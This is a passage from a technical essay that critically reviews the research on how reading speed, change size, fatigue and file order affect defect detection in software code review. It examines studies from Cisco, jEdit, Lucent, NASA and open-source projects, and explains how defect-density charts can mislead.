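|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| 91 | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| 200 | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| 400 | 10 | 192 | 202 |

The total time is lowest at about 91 lines per labour-hour, where reading time equals the extra time spent on missed defects. Reading more slowly than that adds more reading time than it saves in testing. If a defect took 8 hours to find and fix in testing, the extra time per missed defect would fall from 16 hours to 4, and the best rate would double to about 183. A team whose missed defects are hard to trace, or may never be found, should read more slowly than one with quick and thorough tests.

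The same model also shows the drawback of judging inspections by defects found per hour. Under McCann's straight line, defects found per hour of preparation peak at 667 lines per labour-hour, a rate at which reviewers miss half of the defects. Inspecting a thousand lines at that rate would take only 6 hours, but the missed defects would add 320 hours to testing. The total of 326 hours is almost four times the minimum.

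## How much does detection fall when one review covers more code?

In the most direct experiment on change size, developers found 59 percent of the defects in a 31-line change and 35 percent of those in two larger changes of 233 and 490 lines. They also read the larger changes more than twice as fast, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of speed. The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from an older, weaker study that a software vendor carried out at Cisco.

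### The Cisco study

Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing product MeetingPlace before adding it to the shared code. AgileConnection reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, without specifying whether the lines include comments. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, over three times the maximum the study recommended, though a few huge reviews may have raised the average a lot.

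SmartBear analysed the data and also sold the review tool that the developers used, Code Collaborator. The tool showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the lines reviewed, the hours spent and the defects logged. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the reviews involved no meetings, printouts or stopwatches. The company had an interest in showing that light, tool-based review works, and has used the study to promote the product, but it had no obvious interest in any particular size limit.

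The full account is a chapter in SmartBear's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a 2009 blog post by Conley, describes the chapter in detail. SmartBear did not consider the defects logged in the tool reliable enough, so it picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. It counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, even a clearer variable name. Of the 300 reviews, 61 percent had no defects, which leaves about 117 with at least one.

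SmartBear's first chart plots the density of defects found against review size. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times that density, and larger ones had much less. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Part of the decline comes from dividing by review size, because a single defect in a 20-line change is 50 per thousand lines.

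The second chart plots density against speed. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour had above-average densities, while 87 percent of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour were below average. The 61 percent of reviews that found nothing were all below average too, which makes the 87 percent less striking. AgileConnection's article puts the maximum speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour, and the book reports the best results below 300.

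Conley also describes two findings that are hard to reconcile with the size limit. The book calls the number of defects found per hour constant, at around 15, except for some higher rates in reviews of fewer than 175 lines. It also reports no correlation between the size of a change and the speed at which people read it. These quantities are linked:

found per thousand lines = 1,000 × defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

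A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour finds 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, and 25 per thousand when reading 600. If defect density really fell as changes grew beyond 175 lines, reviewers must have read the larger changes faster or found fewer defects per hour in them.

A constant hourly rate would fit the Lucent data, in which preparation time mattered much more than code size. But the evidence for it at Cisco is weak. According to the book, 94 percent of reviews had fewer than 20 defects an hour, and most of those reviews had none.

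SmartBear's third recommendation is to stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most. The one-hour limit doesn't follow from the other two limits, 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour, although AgileConnection's article derives it from them. Someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour stays within both limits and takes two hours.

According to the article, concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes. According to Conley's account of the book, effectiveness drops sharply after about an hour. However, the developers at Cisco chose how long to review, so the long reviews may have differed from the short ones in other ways.

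Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* still includes the size limit among the "rigid numerical limits" of human code comprehension. It also cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66 to 75 percent of detected defects were in requests of 200 to 400 lines. That percentage does not measure effectiveness, because if most of the code arrived in requests of that size, most of the detected defects would be there too, however well or badly people reviewed the code.

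### One small change and two larger ones

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli measured effectiveness directly in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019). They planted extra defects in three real changes to the text editor jEdit. Fifty developers, most of them professionals and none of them jEdit contributors, reviewed the small change first and then the two larger ones in random order. The reviewers had no time limit and were asked to report only defects that would make the code behave wrongly.

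The line counts in the table cover the lines visible in the new version of the code, including a few unchanged lines around each edit. The speeds are calculated from the average review times.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files changed | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time (minutes) | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Lines per hour | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |
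| Effectiveness | 59% | 35% | 35% |

Change A had twice as many lines as change B, and the developers read it more than twice as fast, yet they found the same share of defects in both. Much of change A was moved code, while change B had more complicated logic, so the number of lines was a poor measure of how hard each was to review. The result contradicts the claim in AgileConnection's article that anyone reading over 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all.

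Because the three changes contained different defects, Baum and colleagues also compared how often developers found one kind of mistake, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 76 percent of developers found it. Change A contained two such mistakes, which developers found 35 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant for each of the two mistakes, whether developers reviewed change A second or last.

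Reading speed could account for this entire drop. On the illustrative curve from the previous section, someone who finds 76 percent of such mistakes at 219 lines an hour would find 22 percent at 1,233. The developers did better than that, so we can explain their result without a separate effect of size. Baum and colleagues list faster reading and lower motivation among the possible causes. To isolate size, they would have needed people to read change A as slowly as the small change, which would have taken more than two hours.

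The experiment also gives an idea of how much density can exaggerate a decline in effectiveness. The developers found 57 defects per thousand lines in the small change and 6 in change A. Density fell by almost 90 percent, while effectiveness fell by 40 percent. The two differ mainly because the small change had far more defects per line before review.

Size may still affect detection when people read at a steady speed. A long review may tire the reviewer. A large change may contain more connections than anyone can keep in mind, and reviewers may give the last files less attention than the first.

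### Fatigue

Developers reviewed the two larger changes in random order, so comparing the first review with the second gives a rough test of fatigue. They found an average of 3.7 defects (39 percent of those present) in the first and 3.0 (31 percent) in the second. They had spent about 39 minutes reviewing when they started the second, well under SmartBear's one-hour mark.

But developers also spent less time on the second large review, 21 minutes instead of 30. They averaged about 8.6 defects an hour in the second and 7.4 in the first, so there is no sign that they had become worse at spotting defects. They found 34 percent of the swapped values when change A was the first large review and 36 percent when it was the second, so the order made almost no difference for those defects.

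Boredom or a wish to be finished would produce the same pattern as fatigue. The number of defects people found was not closely related to how many hours they had already worked that day or how fit they felt. Review time fell less from the first large review to the second among developers who took part at their company, one at a time in a quiet room, than among those who took part online.

The people who finished may also have been unusually persistent. Another 37 gave up during one of the large reviews, and on average they had done worse on the small change than those who finished. A typical developer might therefore tire sooner than these results suggest. Even so, the experiment doesn't support a cut-off at 60 or 90 minutes, because it didn't compare sessions of different lengths.

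### Working memory

Working memory holds a small amount of information for a short time while a person uses it, such as the first half of a sentence while they read the second. Baum and colleagues expected it to matter most for what they call delocalized defects, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from different parts of the code. In the small jEdit change, a method and a call to it elsewhere each looked correct alone, but the method took a column's old position followed by its new one, and the call passed them in the opposite order.

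Checking for such defects becomes harder faster than the code grows. In a change with n separate edited parts, the number of pairs that might conflict is:

possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The small change had 3 parts and 3 pairs, change A had 15 parts and 105 pairs, and change B had 21 parts and 210 pairs. The parts in most pairs are unrelated, but the reader has to work out which ones are related. A reader who spends the same time on every line spends five times as long on a change that is five times as large, but has about 25 times as many pairs to consider. This is the clearest reason why size matters even when review speed stays the same.

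The results for the two types of defect are consistent with this explanation:

| Share found | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects visible in one place | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |
| Delocalized defects | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |

Detection of delocalized defects fell by more than half in the larger changes, compared with less than a third for other defects. But there were only six delocalized defects, and some may have been harder to find than others for reasons unrelated to size.

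Baum and colleagues also tested the working memory of 45 of the developers, who had to remember a series of letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores found more of the delocalized defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation for other defects was near zero. In a regression that controlled for review time, reviewing practice and setting, remembering ten more letters out of 50 was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six delocalized defects. A good memory did not guarantee success, and time spent reviewing was the strongest factor overall.

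If detection falls because large changes overload working memory, it should fall most for people with low working memory scores. Baum and colleagues looked for this and found no significant difference, which counts against the explanation. However, they could easily have missed a difference with 45 people, most of whom had high scores. For now, the experiment links working memory to finding delocalized defects but doesn't show that memory causes the decline with size.

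### Attention to later files

Popular review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers work down the list. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40 percent of moves between files were to the next file in the list. If reviewers pay less attention as they go down the list, their chance of finding a defect depends partly on the name of the file it is in, and a longer list has more files near the end.

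In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files shown later received fewer comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but it remained after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters, and whether the file contained tests, which attract fewer comments and often come late in the alphabet. However, comments are only a rough measure of attention and reveal little about missed defects.

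The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They also renamed the files so that the list was always alphabetical.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
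| Unhandled corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The first defect was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level, contrary to the comment above it. Moving it from the first file to the last lowered detection by 25 percentage points. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64 percent lower odds, a larger number because odds compare those who found the defect with those who missed it (34 to 22 in the first file, 18 to 32 in the last). With so few participants, the true drop could plausibly be from about 6 to 43 points.

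For the missing "break" statement, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that a reader can recognise this mistake as a familiar pattern, while finding the discount error requires carefully comparing the code with its description. This explanation is plausible, but the sample is too small to show that position matters more for one defect than for the other.

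Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. On the illustrative curve, 29 percent less time would lower detection of the discount error from 61 percent to about 48 percent, which would account for roughly half of the drop. The rest could be poorer concentration or chance. Either way, an average speed for the whole review doesn't show that participants hurried at the end. Few participants noticed the effect, and 73 percent said that position had not affected whether they found the discount error.

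The whole change was shorter than 300 lines, so attention can fade even in a review that keeps to SmartBear's limits. How much it fades in longer reviews is uncertain, partly because many reviewers don't review files in the order listed. *Not One to Rule Them All* looked for evidence of other orders, such as starting with the largest edit. A reviewer who does that may neglect the small files instead of the last ones listed.

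### Changes that are too small

In *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked beyond review comments to what happened to the files afterwards. They collected 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. For each file changed again in a later pull request, they checked whether the next change was a bug fix. If it was, they counted the file as having had a latent bug, meaning one that the earlier review had missed.

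| Files in the pull request | Files counted as having a latent bug |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | over 60% |
| 10 | 35% |
| More than 20 | over 59% |

The rate was lowest for medium-sized pull requests, and the smallest ones did no better than the largest. A file's position in the list mattered much less. The rate rose from 56.7 percent for the first file to 61.5 percent for the thirtieth, and this increase may partly reflect size, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file.

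Rahman and colleagues think that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. The swapped values in jEdit, a delocalized defect, show how this could happen. If the developer had submitted the method and the call in separate pull requests, each reviewer would have seen code that looked reasonable, and only someone who looked up the other half would have noticed the mistake.

Each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7 percent. Compounded from 2 files to 20, this lowers the odds by about 80 percent. But files that received comments were slightly more likely to be counted as having a latent bug, probably because reviewers comment on difficult code, which also breaks more often.

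The study did not measure context, so it does not establish that small changes are risky because they lack it. Its definition of a latent bug is also crude. It counted a change as a bug fix if the description contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail", and the bug might have been in the file for years before the review that supposedly missed it. The method also leaves out files that nobody changed again, including many that reviewers may have checked successfully. This helps explain why the study labeled 57 percent of the files it analyzed as having a latent bug.

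Small pull requests may also differ from larger ones in purpose. Many are bug fixes in troublesome code, which is likely to need another fix soon. The comparison of sizes did not adjust for the purpose of the change or the project it came from, so a few unusual projects could have produced the low rate at ten files. Size also explained little of the variation. Rahman and colleagues measured size in files and excluded pull requests with only one. Their smallest category could include a two-file change of 1,000 lines but not a one-line fix, so their results cannot be used to confirm or refute a limit in lines.

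They warn against treating ten files, or any other number, as a universal target. The experiments also don't show a boundary at 200 or 400 lines. Developers found the same share of the defects in a 233-line change as in a 490-line one, and a file's position in the list affected detection even in a change of fewer than 300 lines. Two hundred lines of renamed variables are easier to check than 50 lines that alter how several parts of a program work together. An author who splits the second kind of change to stay under a limit may separate pieces that a reviewer needs to compare.

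## How much of the reported decline is real?

Reviewers seem to miss more when they read faster or take on more code, but the loss is probably much smaller than the best-known charts suggest. Two of the main studies counted missed defects. In one, the share of defects caught was about a fifth lower when developers read their own programs faster. In the other, it was about two fifths lower for the larger jEdit changes. Comparisons of defect density, the number of defects found per line or page, show steeper falls, such as the sixfold difference per page in NASA's records. Density exaggerates the decline whenever small changes contain more defects per line than large ones. Slow reviews may also be slow because the reviewer kept finding defects.

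### Lines on both axes

Defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, can fall as changes grow even if reviewers catch the same share of defects. If a 100-line change has 5 defects and a 1,000-line change has 20, reviewers who catch 60 percent of the defects in each will find 3 in the small change and 12 in the large one. Density falls by 60 percent, from 30 to 12. If each review took an hour, density would also fall by 60 percent as review speed rose from 100 to 1,000 lines an hour.

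The reason is a simple identity:

found per thousand lines = effectiveness × defects present per thousand lines

A density chart therefore measures changes in effectiveness only if the code has the same number of defects per line at every change size and review speed. In the example, the small change had 50 defects per thousand lines and the large one had 20.

Researchers met this problem earlier in studies of module size, many of which reported that small modules had more defects per line than large ones. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, argue that arithmetic alone can produce this pattern. They use a formula by Chayes for the correlation between a ratio and its own denominator. Applied to defect density and size, when the number of defects has nothing to do with size, it is:

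correlation ≈ −(spread of size) ÷ √((spread of size)² + (spread of defects)²)

Each spread is a standard deviation divided by its mean. If the two spreads are equal, the correlation between density and size is about −0.7. According to Shape of Code's *Plotting artifacts when the axis involves lines of code* (2019), density plotted against lines of code is perhaps the most common chart with this flaw.

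El-Emam and colleagues use medical data to show how badly such a ratio can mislead. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of packs smoked per day, but deaths divided by packs are highest among the lightest smokers, so the ratio makes smoking a quarter of a pack a day look most dangerous.

Defect density does not always fall as size grows, although El-Emam and colleagues cite a 1997 simulation by Rosenberg in which density and size were always negatively correlated. As they point out themselves, density stays flat if defects rise in proportion to size. If defects rise faster than size, density rises too.

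In *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*, Malaiya (2000) objects to Rosenberg on different grounds. If the number of defects doesn't depend on module size, a 1,000-line module has no more defects than a 10-line module, so its defect density really is lower. The falling chart then describes the code accurately and misleads only if someone takes it to show how well reviewers perform.

Larger modules can have fewer defects per line, so reviewers can find fewer per line in them while catching the same share. In a Fortran project that Malaiya tabulates, modules of up to 50 lines had 16 known defects per thousand lines, while the 13 modules of about 150 to 200 lines had 7.6. Reviewers who caught 60 percent of the defects in both groups would have found 9.6 per thousand lines in the small modules and 4.6 in the larger ones. Malaiya also quotes later work on Mozilla and Eclipse, in which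 defects increased with module size but more slowly than size did.

The density of defects found can also hide a decline in effectiveness. In an Ada project, modules of 161 to 250 lines had 1.8 defects per thousand lines, and those above 1,050 lines had 8.3. If reviewers had caught 60 percent of the defects in the first group and 20 percent in the second, the density of defects found would have risen from 1.1 to 1.7 per thousand lines while effectiveness fell by two thirds. These figures are for whole modules, and proposed changes may follow a different pattern.

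Measured defect density also varies more among small changes than among large ones. Suppose changes of every size average 10 defects per thousand lines, spread at random, and reviewers find them all. About 82 percent of 20-line changes would have no defects, and the rest would have at least 50 per thousand lines. Nearly all 1,000-line changes would have between 4 and 16. The average is the same for both sizes, but only small changes would have very high densities, as on SmartBear's Cisco chart.

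Laitenberger and colleagues warn that size appears on both sides of the equation in a 1987 paper by Christenson and Huang on inspections at Bell Labs. That paper reported that the variance of defect density is inversely proportional to the size of the code unit, which is what random scatter would produce. The warning does not apply to the 1988 Bell Labs model, whose outcome was the share of defects found.

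### Finding defects takes time

Reviewers have to stop reading to confirm a defect and write it down. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) raised this point in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, when they returned to their 88 inspections at Lucent. They had set no limit on preparation time, so reviewers took as long as they thought they needed.

In 233 individual reports, preparation time correlated at only 0.26 with the number of defects found in preparation. Meeting length correlated at 0.57 with the number found in the meeting. Code size correlated at 0.40 with the total found. Porter and colleagues left both times out of their statistical models because a long preparation or meeting may be a result of finding many defects as well as a cause. They pointed this out because Buck's 1981 IBM report had led to advice that reviewers spend a minimum amount of time.

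The table shows how misleading the times can be. Four people each review 200 lines. All of them read for 60 minutes and spend another 5 minutes on each defect they find.

| Invented review | Defects present | Found | Total minutes | Lines per hour | Found per thousand lines | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor code | 10 | 6 | 90 | 133 | 30 | 60% |
| Good code | 5 | 3 | 75 | 160 | 15 | 60% |
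| Sharp reviewer | 10 | 8 | 100 | 120 | 40 | 80% |
| Less sharp reviewer | 10 | 4 | 80 | 150 | 20 | 40% |

Suppose one pair of reviews compares poor code with good code, and another compares a sharp reviewer with a weaker one. Everyone reads at the same pace, but in each pair one review finds twice as many defects per line and takes longer because of the time spent on them. Counting the missed defects too corrects the comparison between poor and good code, because both reviews find the same share of the defects. It doesn't correct the comparison between reviewers, because the sharper one finds a larger share and looks slower only because of the extra defects. The course data that Kemerer and Paulk analysed have this weakness too, even after the adjustment for each developer's general ability.

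Researchers can reduce the problem by timing the search for each defect separately. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, starts the clock when the reviewer opens the change and restarts it each time they finish with a defect, so the time spent dealing with one defect doesn't count towards the search for the next.

Laitenberger and colleagues set out to follow up the question that Porter and colleagues had left open, this time at Lucent's centre in Nuremberg, but their model assumes that preparation effort affects the number of defects found and not the reverse. Because the model's three variables are all directly linked, it would fit the data equally well if the number of defects found affected preparation effort. Their coefficient of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect the time reviewers spent on defects they had found.

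### What explained the differences at Lucent

Porter and colleagues also looked for factors present before the inspection began. Their selection procedure kept the project phase, the logarithm of code size and the presence of two particular reviewers. They could not explain why phase should matter, so in the final model they replaced it with the part of the compiler the code belonged to.

The final model explained about half of the variation in the number of defects found. Team size, the number of sessions and whether the author repaired defects between sessions made no significant difference. In a summary on a University of Maryland page, Porter puts the contribution of these procedural choices at 2 percent. The code inspected and the people on the team mattered much more, so a comparison of fast and slow reviews can easily be misleading if the two groups differ in either.

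Project phase could produce such a decline even if speed had no effect on what reviewers noticed. Inspections in the first three months found clearly more defects than later ones, possibly because developers came to understand the system better and made fewer mistakes. If reviewers on such a project also read faster as they got to know the system, defect density would fall as speed rose.

Difficult code can have a similar effect, because it slows reviewers down and tends to contain more defects. But it biases density and effectiveness in opposite directions. Suppose reviewers read difficult code at 150 lines an hour and catch 20 of the 40 defects in every thousand lines, or 50 percent. They read simple code at 300 lines an hour and catch 7 of the 10 defects in every thousand lines, or 70 percent.

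| Invented code | Lines per hour | Found per thousand lines | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 150 | 20 | 50% |
| Simple | 300 | 7 | 70% |

Slow reading looks nearly three times as good as fast reading when judged by density, but worse when judged by effectiveness. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same people read the difficult code at 300 lines an hour. The difference between the two measures could help explain why NASA's older records, which measure defects found, favoured slow inspections, while the 162 industrial inspections that Paulk analysed by effectiveness tended to favour faster ones.

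### Experiments that limit time

Experimenters can avoid these problems by choosing which reviewers get less time. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) did this with requirements documents instead of code. Fifty-four students at Aalto University in Finland reviewed specifications for a cash machine and an online shop while writing test cases for them. The researchers already knew most of the defects from an earlier experiment with the same material.

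The experiment used an incentive instead of a deadline to create time pressure. Students under pressure had their score multiplied by 1.8 if they finished in 5 minutes, by 1 if they took 45 minutes and by 0.2 if they took 85. Most students worked once with this incentive and once without it, which gave 97 results.

| Average per student | With time pressure | Without time pressure | Significance |
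|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | p = 0.342 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 | p = 0.002 |

These averages imply that time pressure cut working time by about a third, from roughly 66 minutes to 44, but students found only 9 percent fewer defects. On the illustrative curve, a reader who finds half of the defects in the full time would find 37 percent in two thirds of that time, or about a quarter fewer. The experiment can't rule out a loss that large, because its confidence interval runs, very roughly, from 30 percent fewer defects to 10 percent more.

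The same data also show why it matters who decides the time. Across all the students, the time they used had a correlation of 0.43 with the number of defects they found. This doesn't establish that slow reading helps, because students still chose when to stop, and those who found more defects had more to write down. Comparing the two conditions avoids this problem, and the difference between them was less than half a defect.

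Time pressure reduced the number of defects found in the cash machine's specification, which everyone reviewed first, but not in the online shop's. Practice may have made up for the pressure in the second session, or the difference may come from the specifications themselves. Students with review experience found slightly more defects under pressure (5.0, compared with 4.5), while those without experience found fewer (4.0, compared with 4.9). This difference between the groups could be due to chance.

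Time limits more clearly reduced effectiveness in manual testing, where people run a program and look for faults. In *More testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen compared testing with and without time restrictions. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, reports that testers under time pressure were less effective but found more defects per hour, and that both differences were highly significant. Mäntylä and colleagues put the hourly gain at 71 percent but acknowledge that the groups in this earlier experiment had not worked under equal conditions.

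The review also covers an experiment by Topi and colleagues on writing database queries. Having less time significantly reduced performance on simple tasks, but the reduction on complex tasks was not significant (p = 0.128). One would expect the opposite if hurrying did the most harm to difficult work, although writing queries is quite different from reviewing code.

The most relevant randomised evidence for code is the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, who did not tell participants that the change contained planted defects. Fewer people found the discount error when it was in the last file. The error was the same in both positions, so a difference in the code cannot explain this result. A difference in reading time could explain at least part of it, because the experiment did not control reading time.

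### Ranking the studies

The table ranks the main studies by three design features: whether the researchers knew the total number of defects, whether they assigned the conditions, and whether they allowed for differences in ability. Knowing the total avoids the problem with density. Assigning the conditions deals with reverse causation and differences in the code, provided that people in each condition review the same material.

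| Study | Total defects known? | Conditions assigned? | Ability controlled? | Result for faster, larger or later reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues, file order | Yes, planted | File position, at random | Yes, by random assignment | 61% to 36% for one defect, 52% to 43% for the other |
| Mäntylä and colleagues, requirements | Mostly | Time pressure | Yes, most students did both | 9% fewer defects, not significant |
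| Baum and colleagues, jEdit | Yes, mostly planted | Only the order of the two large changes | Yes, same people | 59% to 35% |
| Paulk, developers' own C programs | Mostly, from compiling and testing | No | Yes, statistically | 52% to 42% |
| Paulk, 162 industrial inspections | Partly, from later checks | No | No | 61% to 72%, not significant |
| Porter and colleagues, Lucent compiler | No | Team structure, at random | Partly, reviewers drawn at random | Preparation time weakly related to defects found |
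| Laitenberger and colleagues, Lucent Nuremberg | No | No | No | Less preparation, fewer defects found |
| Shull and Seaman, NASA | No | No | No | Half as many defects in older projects, no clear difference in newer ones |
| SmartBear, Cisco | No | No | No | Lower density |
| Kelly and colleagues, JPL | No | No | No | Lower density |

None of the code studies in the table assigned people a reading speed. Changes in the reviewers are hardest to distinguish from changes in the code in the bottom two studies, yet the popular limit of 400 lines and NASA's page rates are based largely on them. The results of those two studies are compatible with either a real decline or no decline.

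The best estimate of the effect of speed is probably from Paulk's regression on the course data, where effectiveness falls by 5 to 10 percentage points between 200 and 400 lines an hour. The developers wrote set exercises, so their code varied less in difficulty than industrial code does. The time they spent on the defects they found probably makes the estimate somewhat too high for people reading their own small programs, though not necessarily for people reading a colleague's code.

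No comparable estimate exists for size. In the jEdit experiment, Baum and colleagues measured effectiveness directly, so differences in defect density cannot explain the drop. But reading speed and the surrounding code also differed between the changes, so size alone may have caused anything from none of the drop to most of it.

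## Do the limits hold in pull-request review of human-written code?

Before AI systems wrote much code, programmers in large open-source projects usually proposed changes of a few dozen lines, far below the old size limits. It is much harder to tell whether reviewers read those changes slowly enough, because review tools log when a change arrives and when someone approves it, but not how long anyone spends reading. Researchers who used the time from arrival to approval as a substitute for reading time linked hurried review to later defects in some software releases but not in others.

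### How meetings gave way to small patches

Inspection meetings lost much of their justification in the 1990s because of research described in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014). In 1993, Votta reported that inspectors could find almost all defects while preparing alone, and that scheduling the meetings took up 20 percent of an inspection's calendar time. Perry and colleagues later ran a controlled experiment in industry, in which inspectors found as many defects without meetings as with them. Porter and colleagues had reported that about 30 percent of the defects at Lucent first came up in the meeting, but Perry's result suggests that reviewers can compensate for not having one. Other studies concluded that two reviewers were enough.

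Open-source developers rarely worked at the same time or in the same place, so they had never relied on meetings. An author emailed a proposed change, called a patch, to a mailing list, and anyone on the list could reply. Like pull-request review, patch review had no moderator and no set reading pace. Most projects reviewed patches before adding them to the shared code. Some also let trusted developers add their changes before others reviewed them.

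Rigby and colleagues measured both kinds of review in the 1995–2008 archives of six projects: the web server Apache, the version-control system Subversion, the operating systems Linux and FreeBSD, and the desktop environments KDE and GNOME. The table gives the range of the projects' medians, except in the second row.

| | Reviewed before adding | Reviewed after adding |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added or deleted | 11 to 32 | 12 to 35 |
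| Three quarters of changes were no larger than | 37 to 174 lines | 46 to 137 lines |
| Reviewers who replied | 2 in all projects but GNOME | 1 |
| Time to first reply | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Time to last reply | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Issues raised | 1 or 2 | 1 |

Fagan's planning figures allowed 300 lines a session, about nine times the largest of these medians. At 200 lines an hour, a 32-line patch takes just under 10 minutes to read and a 174-line patch takes 52 minutes. The projects required each contribution to be small, complete and independent of other changes, which Rigby and colleagues consider essential to how the projects reviewed code.

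The times in the table are mostly waiting time. A 32-line patch that gets its first reply after 2.3 hours appears to have been reviewed at 14 lines an hour, even if the reviewer opened it only a minute before replying. The archives therefore show that reviewers replied promptly, but not whether they read the patches carefully.

They also don't show who read a patch without replying. Rigby and colleagues counted a patch as reviewed only if someone answered, and the share that nobody answered ranged from 3 percent on Subversion to 66 percent on FreeBSD. Some developers said in interviews that they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it. When review came after the commit, only 3 to 8 percent of changes got a reply. Someone may have read the rest carefully and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have read them.

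### Larger patches drew only slightly more comments

Rigby and colleagues also modelled how many issues reviewers raised. They counted an issue each time a reviewer broke into the quoted patch with a comment, so their total includes questions and false alarms. With the other factors in the model held constant:

issues raised ∝ (lines changed + 1)^0.17

Doubling a patch from 17 to 34 lines raised the number of issues by only 12 percent, so issues per line fell by 44 percent. This looks like a steep loss of attention in patches that would take about 10 minutes to read at the old speed limit.

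Leaving out the patches without replies could account for much of the decline. Suppose reviewers raise an average of 0.25 issues on 17-line patches and 0.5 on 34-line patches, spread at random, so that attention per line is the same. Most patches then draw no comment and drop out of the data. The rest average 1.13 issues in the smaller group and 1.27 in the larger, an increase of only 12 percent although the patches are twice as long. Reviews in these projects usually raised more issues than in this example, so the exclusion probably explains only part of the decline.

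The number of reviewers had a larger effect than patch size. Going from one reviewer to two was associated with 46 percent more issues. However, obvious problems in a patch may attract a second reviewer, so the extra reviewer may not account for the whole increase.

### Approval at more than 200 lines an hour

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied defects that surfaced after release, which can show what reviewers missed, unlike comment counts. They examined two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, one of VTK, which processes 3D graphics, and one of ITK, which processes medical and other images. All three projects used Gerrit, a web-based review tool. The researchers counted the defects fixed in each component (a directory of code) in the six months after release, and used regression to adjust for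 the component's size, earlier defects, number of authors and other features.

They called a change "hastily reviewed" if it was approved at more than 200 lines an hour, counting from when the author uploaded it. They took this limit from Kemerer and Paulk's analysis of developers reviewing their own small programs. To separate hasty review from no review, they kept only the components in which every change had been reviewed. This left 1,201 components in Qt 5.0.0, 1,175 in Qt 5.1.0 and 125 in ITK, but too few in VTK to analyse.

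Components with a larger share of hastily reviewed changes had more defects in Qt 5.1.0, but the link was not significant in Qt 5.0.0 or ITK. Approval without any discussion was associated with more defects in all three releases.

McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so a forecast of 0.1 defects appears as one. This affects their Qt 5.1.0 model's prediction that a typical component should have a defect once a tenth of its changes are hastily reviewed. It also affects their main estimates, such as the five additional defects in Qt 5.0.0 components where developers had approved most of their own changes.

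The measure of haste depends heavily on change size, because the longest time that counts as hasty is:

hours from upload to approval = lines changed ÷ 200

A 20-line change counts as hastily reviewed only if someone approves it within 6 minutes of upload, and a 1,000-line change only if someone approves it within 5 hours. A reviewer who opens the small change an hour after upload and approves it in ten seconds is therefore not counted as hasty. Someone who starts on the large change at upload and approves it after four hours of review is. In Rigby's projects, even the first reply to a typical patch took about two hours or more, so few small patches could have counted as hastily reviewed.

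McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses reviews that start late and are then rushed, but say the reviews it flags were certainly rushed. However, a component may have many flagged changes because its changes are large, and the regression did not include the size of individual changes. The result for Qt 5.1.0 could therefore reflect size, speed or both. Lowering the threshold to 100 lines an hour barely changed the models, so the study does not particularly support a limit of 200 lines an hour.

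The same data show how much the result can depend on the analysis. McIntosh and colleagues also tested whether components had fewer defects when a larger share of their changes had been reviewed. The next table gives the simplest comparison, which does not adjust for other differences between components.

| Release | Components with a defect, where every change was reviewed | Components with a defect, where some changes were not |
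|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
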